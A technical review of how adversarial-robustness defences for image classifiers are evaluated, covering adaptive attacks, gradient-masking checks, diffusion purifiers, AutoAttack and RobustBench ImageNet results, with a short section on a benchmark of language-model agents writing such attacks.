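By 2020 almost every new defence paper included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They had chosen these from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it to the new defence.

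The 13 attacks needed no new techniques. For each defence, the researchers read the paper and the code, guessed which part was stopping the attack, wrote a loss that would avoid the problem and chose a method to optimise it. If the attack failed, they revised the guess using what they had learned. They kept each attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack. When a defence had many parts, defeating one or two was often enough.

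They also found many losses that measured success so poorly that even a perfect optimiser could fail. Cross-entropy can have this fault even with an ordinary three-class network. Suppose one allowed change to an image gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, where the first class is correct, and another gives 0.48, 0.52 and 0. The first change has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.73, but only the second causes an error. An optimiser that finds the highest loss therefore returns an image that the network classifies correctly. The margin loss avoids this problem. If a defence also rejects suspicious images, the attack needs a loss that accounts for the rejection.

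No single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Automatic warnings

Software can detect some common attack failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six warnings that an evaluator can compute from a gradient attack and the model.

| Warning | How to measure it | Usual repair |
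|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use a smooth substitute on the backward pass |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The run finds a misclassified image but returns a correctly classified one | Return the best image found |
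| Incomplete search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the whole defence |
| Failed unlimited attack | The attack fails even without a norm budget | Change the loss |

For example, if the best loss rises from 0.2 to 4.2 over a run and gains 0.3 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 7.5% of the increase and the attack should continue. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so any increase triggers the warning.

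Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences on 100 images each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one warning. Accuracies in those evaluations ranged from 32% to 95%, but none exceeded 9% after the attacks were repaired. For one defence, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree in their errors, accuracy fell from 48% under ten steps of PGD to 0% under 100. Attacks on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one triggered no warnings.

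The last warning in the table, a failed unlimited attack, is harder to interpret. It appeared for all six recent robust models tested, so those evaluations were called unreliable. One of these models, the network of Carmon and colleagues, scored 59% and 55% under two versions of Auto-PGD. Its AutoAttack score on the full test set is 59.5%, so a failed unlimited attack need not mean that the figure at the normal budget is far off. An attack that triggers no warning may still be weak for a reason that nobody has catalogued.

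*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes another automatic screen and reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged did have gradient masking. This figure doesn't account for masked models that the screen missed. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that TRADES training can mask gradients at some settings, so evaluators should check even well-established training methods.

A smooth loss curve may not show that a model is robust, particularly at a perturbation budget other than the one plotted. Durgule compared two small networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Under attacks at 0.1, their average loss curves were smooth and similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps, and their robust accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At 0.2, which the curves did not cover, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. The comparison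 is weaker evidence against inferring robustness at the plotted budget, and it covers only one architecture and one dataset.

### Planting an adversarial example

In all these checks, the evaluator doesn't know whether there was an adversarial example to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove this uncertainty in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by altering the defended network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. If the attack can't find that example, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the defence is strong.

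For a standard classifier, the test works as follows.

1. Take a test image and sample random points around it, some well inside the norm budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended network and record the values just before the final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new two-class layer, and train it to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in the other.
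4. Discard the image if the new layer doesn't separate the points perfectly. Otherwise every edge point is an adversarial example for the new classifier.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

An attack's score on the test is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

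The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences. One attack, on a defence that nobody had previously broken, scored 0.04, and its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Freezing these statistics and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test could not reveal this bug because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

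A strong attack can also fail a test that is harder than the original problem. Four improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they had broken the defences they were tested on. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a very hard test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then comparing the attack with random search. The test's two-class problem has only one wrong label, so it can't reveal that an attack is poor at choosing among ImageNet's 999 wrong labels.

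### Can language models write the attacks?

When Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks resist automation, language models could not yet read a defence's code and write an attack on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

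An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75%, but only 13% of the real defences. The paper gives the number of real defences broken as six of 51 in the text and nine in a figure caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises (13) but more real defences (11).

Most failures happened before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. The agents never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients.

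Those models are now well out of date, so the percentages are little guide to what current ones can do. In March 2026 the public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, included no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Talluri quoted the 2025 figures a month later. Even so, 11 successes on real research code weaken the claim that automation is impossible.

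### A worked checklist

Suppose a paper reports 40% robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The defence rounds every colour value to a multiple of 8 and passes the result to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its designers attacked it using untargeted PGD with ten steps of 0.5/255, cross-entropy loss and one random start. They left out the rounding when computing gradients and applied it only when classifying the final images. An evaluator could proceed as follows, though the defence and all results here are invented.

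1. **Check the reach.** Ten steps of 0.5 cover five colour levels, but crossing the allowed range takes eight. More than a third of the values can't reach the end that the gradient favours.
2. **Check the gradient.** With the rounding included, the gradient is zero for every image. Many attacked images also fool the ResNet-50 alone but not the full defence, so the attack has been aimed at the wrong model.
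3. **Compare simple attacks.** A single step of 4/255 leaves 37% accuracy, three points less than the ten-step attack. At 128/255, with larger steps, PGD still leaves 3%, when at most 0.1% is possible. Both results show that the attack is faulty.
4. **Try attacks without gradients.** On 100 of the images, SPSA breaks six that PGD missed. Random search breaks none, which tells the evaluator almost nothing.
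5. **Repair the attack.** The evaluator keeps the rounding on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass. Ten steps now leave 33% accuracy.
6. **Run it to convergence.** With a step size of 1/255, 100 steps leave 26.0% and 200 leave 25.8%. Five restarts lower this to 25.1%, and targeting the nine most likely wrong classes in turn lowers it to 21.5%.
7. **Plant a weakness.** The original attack scores 0.41 on the planted test, the repaired one 0.97 and random search 0.08. SPSA no longer breaks any image that the repaired attack misses.
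8. **Combine the results by image.** An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. This leaves 210 of the 1,000, or 21.0%, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points either way.
9. **Remove the defence.** The same attacks leave the ResNet-50 without rounding at 21.4%, a difference of four images.

The evaluator can report that robust accuracy on these images is at most 21.0% at 4/255, and that the rounding adds no measurable robustness beyond what adversarial training provides. A better attack might lower the figure again.

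## How are defences that randomise or purify the image tested?

Some defences try to destroy the adversarial perturbation by changing the image before classifying it. They resize it at random, add noise, compress it or redraw it with a generative model. Plain PGD can fail against them because the gradient is random or missing, or because computing it needs more memory than a graphics card has.

### Averaging over random draws

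One of the ImageNet defences that Uesato and colleagues broke resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers had tested the defence by attacking a fixed set of resized versions, so the perturbation could overfit to those versions. Uesato and colleagues drew a new size and padding at every step, so their attack increased the average loss rather than the loss for any one version.

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let φ be the random change to the image and f the classifier. The attack estimates the gradient of the average loss from N independent draws φ₁ to φ_N:

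∇ₓ E[L(f(φ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ₓL(f(φᵢ(x)), y)

PGD then takes its usual step. It should not stop at the first misclassification, because the next draw may give the correct label again. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) recommends that the attack keep raising the expected loss.

The attacker also chooses how many random draws of the gradient to average at each step. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is +1, and each draw adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 4. The average of N draws has the right sign with probability Φ(√N/4), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With a budget of 4 colour levels and a step size of 1, the perturbation drifts towards +4, but steps with the wrong sign push it back. The table shows the average perturbation over a long run.

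| Draws per step | Steps in the right direction | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 71% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 87% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.0 |

Smaller steps also average out the noise. With one draw and a step size of 0.5, the average change is 3.0, though the attack needs more steps to reach it. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws takes 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, each through the whole defence.

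Averaging can also cancel useful gradients. Suppose brightening a pixel causes an error on half the draws and darkening it causes an error on the other half. The gradients average to about zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, although either change would work half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that this problem is common with diffusion purifiers, and their attack gives more weight to draws that share a weakness.

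Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) dispute the benefit in *DiffBreak*. After correcting the gradient code, they found the weighted attack about as strong as ordinary averaging against one CIFAR-10 purifier, with accuracy of 38.3% under the weighted attack and 39.5% under averaging. The weighted attack was weaker against another purifier, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% under averaging.

### Replacing a missing gradient

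By the chain rule, the gradient through a preprocessing step φ is

∇ₓL(f(φ(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), at u = φ(x)

where J holds the slopes of φ. For rounding, J is zero almost everywhere. BPDA, the method that broke thermometer encoding, replaces J with the slopes of a similar, smooth function and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The simplest substitute is the identity, which leaves

∇ₓL(f(φ(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), at u = φ(x)

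For example, if the defence rounds a pixel value of 101 to 104, the attack computes the gradient at 104 and applies it to the original value of 101. If the defence is also random, the evaluator averages these approximate gradients over random draws.

The identity is a good substitute only if φ barely changes the image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition, but diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, and BPDA is much less effective against them. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested GDMP, a purifier that uses the original image to guide the denoising. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GDMP kept 75.6% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.1% when the attack used gradients through an approximation of the purifier.

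Testing with BPDA also failed to show that guidance made GDMP less robust. Without guidance, GDMP scored 75.2% under BPDA, almost the same as with it, but 38.4% under the stronger attack. With a second form of guidance, it scored only 6.9% under the stronger attack.

Still, BPDA is sometimes the better attack. Wang and colleagues tested a purifier that optimises the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model. On ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, BPDA reduced accuracy to 28.3%, compared with 55.3% for PGD with the purifier's own gradient, so it makes sense to run both.

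### DiffPure

The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a pretrained image generator. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the possibly adversarial image x:

x* = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η

Here η is standard Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time increases. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no retraining.

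Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, but too much noise destroys the content that the classifier needs. Kang, Song and Li (2023) measured this trade-off in *DiffAttack*, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With 50 diffusion steps, accuracy was 71.9% without an attack and 12.5% under attack. With 150 steps the figures were 67.8% and 28.1%, and with 200 they were 65.6% and 26.8%. Some of the gain from more steps may come from a harder gradient calculation rather than true robustness.

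Ordinary backpropagation stores the internal values of every network evaluation, so its memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards from the purified image. This method's memory use is constant, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

When AutoAttack used these gradients with perturbations of up to 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet was about 41% to 44%, depending on the classifier. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure's accuracy under attack was up to 7.7 points higher than that of adversarial training.

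### Better gradients

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate, a version of the denoising process with fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation would fit in memory. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.8% under PGD with a 20-step surrogate. The defence itself took 100 denoising steps. Shorter surrogates weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 50.1% with 10 steps and 62.9% with four.

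Kang and colleagues used checkpointing to compute gradients through the full denoising process. Their program stores only the image after each denoising step. During backpropagation, it reruns one step at a time to recover the network's internal values, then discards them. On CIFAR-10, backpropagating through 20 steps took about 39 GB of memory without checkpointing and 2.8 GB with it. They also added a loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy ones, which gives the attack a useful signal before the final classification.

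Kassis and colleagues then found errors in earlier checkpointing code. In some programs, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass. Other programs left out the gradient through the guidance. The second error matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported CIFAR-10 accuracy was about 92%. With the missing gradient restored, a majority vote over 128 purified copies classified fewer than 28% of images correctly.

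The next table shows the ImageNet results for DiffPure, all at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last three columns each give robust accuracy with a different classifier.

| Source | Steps | Draws per step | Images | Scoring | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 512 | one draw | 40.9% | 44.4% | 43.2% |
| Lee and Kim | 20 | 20 | 512 | one draw | 38.7% | – | – |
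| Kang and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 512 | one draw | 28.1% | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 100 | 16 | 256 | majority of 8 | – | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 100 | 16 | 256 | any error in 8 | – | 12.1% | 21.1% |

Lee and Kim's result for DiffPure is only slightly below the original, but they used 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Even 20 steps were enough to eliminate DiffPure's lead over adversarial training, as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 39.1% under their 20-step attack.

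The third row may be based on fewer than the stated 512 images. Its three accuracies match 18, 20 and 21 out of 64 to the printed precision, which would be an unlikely coincidence with 512 images. With 64 images, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure on 256 images from the ten easy classes. Their attack used ten draws per step and 150 steps spread over three restarts. At 4/255, it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy over the draws from 97.0% to 38.4%, while PGD with ordinary averaging reduced it to 54.3%.

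Purification can also harm a classifier that is already robust. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim measured 69.0% for an adversarially trained network alone and 58.2% with a diffusion purifier in front of it.

Computation still limits these tests. Lee and Kim estimated that a single CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 steps, 20 draws and 30 network calls per purification would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics card. That setting has since become common, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps and 20 draws with exact gradients. ImageNet tests still normally use small samples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reran two newer purifiers on 256 images. One scored 69.5, against a published 74.5, and the other scored 72.3, against a published 70.3. Sampling error alone could explain both differences.

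Kassis and colleagues also attacked DiffPure without a norm budget. They altered images with learned smoothing filters, which change neighbouring pixels together, and limited the LPIPS distance to 0.05. ImageNet accuracy fell to 0% for all three classifiers they tried, even with majority voting. This is a different threat model, so the result is only weak evidence of robustness at 4/255. Some newer purifiers may resist this attack better. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced two standard purifiers to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the proposed defence remained substantially more robust.

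### One draw, a vote or any error?

A random defence can label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so there is no fixed set of adversarial examples. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore defines an attack's success by what happens when the attacker submits an image.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the defence labels attacked image i correctly on a fresh random draw. Testing each image once estimates the average of pᵢ. Counting an image as robust only if the defence labels it correctly on all N draws estimates the average of pᵢᴺ. Scoring each image by a majority vote over many draws roughly gives the share of images with pᵢ above one half.

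Suppose that, of 100 attacked images, the defence classifies 30 correctly with probability p = 1 on each random draw, 40 with p = 0.8 and 30 with p = 0.2. One draw per image gives 68% accuracy on average, and a vote over nine draws gives about 70%. Requiring ten correct answers in a row gives 34%.

The one-draw test gives an unbiased estimate of average accuracy if the evaluator uses fresh noise, so Kassis and colleagues' description of it as statistically invalid seems too strong. But it cannot show whether the errors come from a few images that always fail or from many that sometimes do. Wang and colleagues found that 46.3% of CIFAR-10 images under attack failed only some of the time when defended with DiffPure.

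The strictest score also depends on when the evaluator checks for errors. Kassis and colleagues check eight purified copies at each of up to 100 steps and stop at the first error, so they can check up to 800 copies of one image. If the defence had a 0.5% chance of error on each copy, an image would fail this test 98% of the time even if the attack had no effect. Their 12.1% therefore applies to an attacker who can make many attempts.

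Choosing the attack's best step after it has run causes a similar problem. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a purifier's accuracy averaged 28.1% over steps 50 to 100 of a PGD attack, with a minimum of 21.9%. The minimum is partly luck, which an evaluator can remove by choosing an image with one set of random draws and testing it with another.

### Is resampling part of the defence?

Defenders can reply that fresh noise at test time is part of the system. An attacker who knows the model still cannot predict the noise, so a test that reveals it in advance gives the attacker more than a white-box threat model requires. Nie and colleagues list this randomness as one advantage of diffusion models.

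The reply is sound for an attacker with one attempt. But someone trying to get past a spam filter can resubmit the image, and an image with a 90% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt is classified correctly all ten times only 35% of the time. A login system may block the account after ten failures, and Wang and colleagues chose ten draws with this case in mind. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets. A vote makes resubmission less useful, but it multiplies the computation for every image, including harmless ones.

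Researchers also disagree about whether these defences work because of their randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact noise and concluded that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks and do little to remove perturbations. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that making random defences deterministic did not reduce their robustness. The results may differ because the studies fixed the noise in different ways or examined different defences.

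### Why RobustBench restricts these defences

RobustBench ranks models by AutoAttack, so it admits only models on which AutoAttack is likely to be reliable. A model must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image, which excludes defences that use rounding. It must give the same output every time for the same image, which excludes DiffPure. It must also classify without running an optimisation loop, which excludes purifiers that optimise each image.

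Without these rules, a leaderboard could rank two defences about equal when one is weaker, as Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 results show. AutoAttack's version for random defences left DiffPure at 63.6% accuracy and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture at 63.4%. Under PGD with 20 draws per step, DiffPure kept only 46.8%, while the trained network kept 66.0%.

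## How robust are ImageNet classifiers under current tests?

The best ImageNet classifier on the *RobustBench* leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 59.68% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Figures like this usually come from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. The evaluator chooses only the norm and the budget, so two groups that test the same network on the same images with the same settings should get nearly the same result.

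### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard version runs its attacks in a fixed order.

1. Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, makes one untargeted run of 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD then makes nine targeted runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. These runs use a targeted form of the DLR loss.
3. FAB, Croce and Hein's boundary attack, targets nine classes in the same way. It looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
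4. Square makes one run of up to 5,000 forward passes and never computes a gradient. It shifts the colours in a randomly placed square, keeps the shift if the loss improves, and moves on to smaller squares as the run continues.

Each attack runs only on the images the earlier attacks failed on. Any wrong label counts as a success, even in a targeted run, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

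A *RobustBench* tutorial tests the network of Carmon and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a shortened version of AutoAttack, which runs Auto-PGD with two untargeted losses. Without an attack, the network labels 46 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes it misclassify 19 of these, leaving 27 correct (54%). Auto-PGD with the DLR loss then causes one more error, for a final robust accuracy of 52%. An ordinary PGD attack with default settings gives a robust accuracy of 58%.

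The second attack needs its own loss because the ordinary DLR loss can fail with a target. If the correct class has the highest logit and the target has the third highest, simply putting the target's logit into the top of the DLR fraction gives −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎). This is always −1, so its gradient is zero. The targeted version changes the denominator:

DLR(x, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

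For logits of (40, 30, 20, 10), with the first class correct and the third as the target, this loss is −20/25, or −0.8. It changes with the target's logit, but multiplying all the logits by a constant still has no effect.

The two Auto-PGD attacks find most of the adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the networks tested. Square is most useful when gradients are misleading. If it fools the classifier on many images that the three gradient attacks missed, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking and design an attack for that defence.

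AutoAttack takes far more computation than a typical PGD test, mostly on images that survive the attacks. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes on ten ImageNet networks under ℓ∞. AutoAttack averaged 2,794 passes per image on a network with 27.7% robust accuracy and 5,347 on one with 53.9%. These averages imply that an image that survives all four attacks takes nearly 10,000 passes, compared with 200 for a single 100-step PGD run. Testing a network with 60% robust accuracy therefore takes about 30 million passes on 5,000 images and about 300 million on the full validation set.

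### The ImageNet leaderboard

*RobustBench* uses 5,000 validation images for its ImageNet tests. A common way to prepare them is to resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224. The project warns that even accuracy on clean images can vary slightly between software versions.

The table shows selected entries at 4/255. Swin, ViT and XCiT are transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design features taken from transformers. The final letter gives the size, from T (tiny) through S and B to L (large).

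| Rank | Network | Year | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, masked-image pretraining | 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | 2023 | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 2023 | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 8 | Swin-B | 2023 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| 16 | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 2023 | 72.72% | 49.46% |
| 19 | XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
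| 23 | Swin-B | 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |
| 24 | WideResNet-50-2 | 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 25 | ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 27 | ResNet-50 | 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 29 | ResNet-18 | 2020 | 52.92% | 25.32% |
| 30 | ResNet-50, no defence | – | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Under attack, the leading network, by Xu and colleagues, still misclassifies about a quarter of the images it would otherwise get right. That is a large improvement on the undefended ResNet-50, which gets every image wrong. The leading network is only 0.12 percentage points ahead of second place, or six of the 5,000 images.

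Xu's network was still first in June 2026, when Wang listed the ranks of four ImageNet entries. All four ranks match the full leaderboard. But the leaderboard may not reflect the latest research, because its code repository had no updates between the end of March 2025 and at least late August that year, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects.

### What raised the scores

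Much of the improvement came from better training rather than new architectures. The two Swin-B entries in the table have the same architecture and size, but the 2023 network scores almost 18 points higher than the 2022 one. Robust accuracy ranges from 26.24% to 34.96% among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the leaderboard.

The 2023 Swin-B and the entries in second and fifth place come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group trained its large networks. Training lasted 300 epochs, with strong data augmentation and a gradually falling learning rate, and used PGD attacks of only three steps. A network trained against a short attack can therefore withstand a much longer one in testing, although the failure of logit pairing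 showed that this doesn't always happen.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used long training and heavy augmentation, but they also started adversarial training from networks that others had trained on clean images and replaced the first layer. A vision transformer usually cuts the image into separate patches and turns each into a list of numbers in a single linear step. Singh and colleagues instead used a convolutional stem, a short series of convolutions over small, overlapping areas.

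They found that the new stem increased ℓ∞ robustness and helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which weren't used in training. The leaderboard results suggest that a network without the stem can do equally well under ℓ∞ attacks. The ConvNeXt-L without the stem scores 0.8 points higher than the one with it, while at size B the network with the stem scores 0.3 points higher. These pairs also differ in their training, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the stem alone.

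The evidence is better for the other norms. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, all three networks from Singh's group ranked near the top under every norm, including ℓ0, which limits how many values an attack can change.

Larger networks also do better, with diminishing returns. Singh's ConvNeXt networks score 49.46% at size T, 52.42% at S, 56.14% at B and 57.70% at L. Going from B to L more than doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 points.

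The contribution of special pretraining is less clear. Xu and colleagues first trained their networks to fill in hidden parts of images. Their Swin-L scores 0.12 points higher than the one from *A Comprehensive Study*, but their Swin-B scores 0.26 points lower. On this evidence, the two training methods work about equally well.

### Training on a billion images

The largest gain outside the leaderboard came from using far more data and computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes AdvXL, which extends adversarial training from about a million images to more than a billion. A billion-parameter network trained this way reached 71.0% ℓ∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, about 11 points above the leaderboard's top entry.

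Ordinary adversarial training at that scale would take an enormous amount of computation. AdvXL reduces it by splitting training into a light pretraining stage on most of the data and a more intensive fine-tuning stage. The method increases both the number of images and the size of the network, so the 71.0% figure alone doesn't show which mattered more.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to compare how robustness varies with training data and model size. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured the share of correctly classified images that an attack made the model get wrong. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in this share, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. At that rate, the whole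 range of dataset sizes would account for a drop of about 13.5 points, roughly the same as one tenfold increase in model size.

These estimates are hard to apply to PGD because the attacks covered images with geometric masks, inserted objects or corruptions, and had no norm budget or access to gradients. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets (correlation 0.59), so the two simple estimates partly measure the same effect.

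### How much does 100-step PGD miss?

A single PGD attack with 100 steps is still a common test, and it now gives results fairly close to AutoAttack's on well-trained ImageNet networks. Reznik and colleagues report results for four networks on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. They took the figures from ARES, the *A Comprehensive Study* group's test library, and confirmed them independently.

| Network | Parameters | No attack | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Difference in points |
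|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |

PGD ranked the four networks correctly, but it overestimated the robustness of the weakest one most. Of the images that ResNet-101 still labelled correctly under PGD, it misclassified about 9% under AutoAttack, compared with 2.5% for Swin-L. Subtracting a standard amount from every PGD result therefore can't correct the error. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the other three, so its larger gap might come from its training, its architecture or its size.

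The targeted runs probably explain part of the difference, since attacks that targeted several wrong classes in turn also beat untargeted attacks on Croce and Hein's ImageNet ResNet-50s. An evaluator who can't run the full ensemble would therefore do better to add targeted runs than to extend a single PGD run to several hundred steps.

These gaps are small compared with the errors in early ImageNet evaluations, but they matter when a new defence claims a gain of one or two points, especially if it was tested with PGD and its baseline with AutoAttack.

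### Where AutoAttack misses adversarial examples

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound, with no estimate of its distance from the true value. Scionis and colleagues looked for a tighter bound by building ensembles from several minimum-norm attacks, repeatedly adding the run that gave the largest improvement for the computation it took. They chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. The largest ensemble uses 12,000 passes per image.

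With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, this ensemble lowered the scores of all ten ImageNet networks, by 2.2 points on average. The table shows the five networks with the highest ℓ2 scores under AutoAttack.

| Model | ℓ2, AutoAttack | ℓ2, large ensemble | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ∞, large ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I4 | 34.3% | 31.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| I9 | 31.6% | 27.4% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| I10 | 31.4% | 27.5% | 53.0% | 53.1% |
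| I2 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| I3 | 20.3% | 15.5% | 53.9% | 54.1% |

On I3, 203 of the 1,000 images withstood AutoAttack, but only 155 withstood the large ensemble. More computation isn't the main reason for the difference, because a smaller ensemble using 4,000 passes per image left only 168 robust. It therefore broke at least 35 images that had withstood nearly 10,000 AutoAttack passes each.

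Under ℓ∞, the large ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on eight of the ten ImageNet networks, equal on one and stronger on one. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks have little room left for improvement because researchers have concentrated on that norm.

Their CIFAR-10 results suggest another reason, which is that AutoAttack's ℓ2 errors may be largest when a network was trained for a different norm. On four networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the large ensemble's ℓ2 scores were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, but on networks trained for ℓ∞ they were up to 1.5 points lower. All ten ImageNet networks had also been trained for ℓ∞. If so, the main ImageNet leaderboard is less affected, because it tests ℓ∞ networks under ℓ∞.

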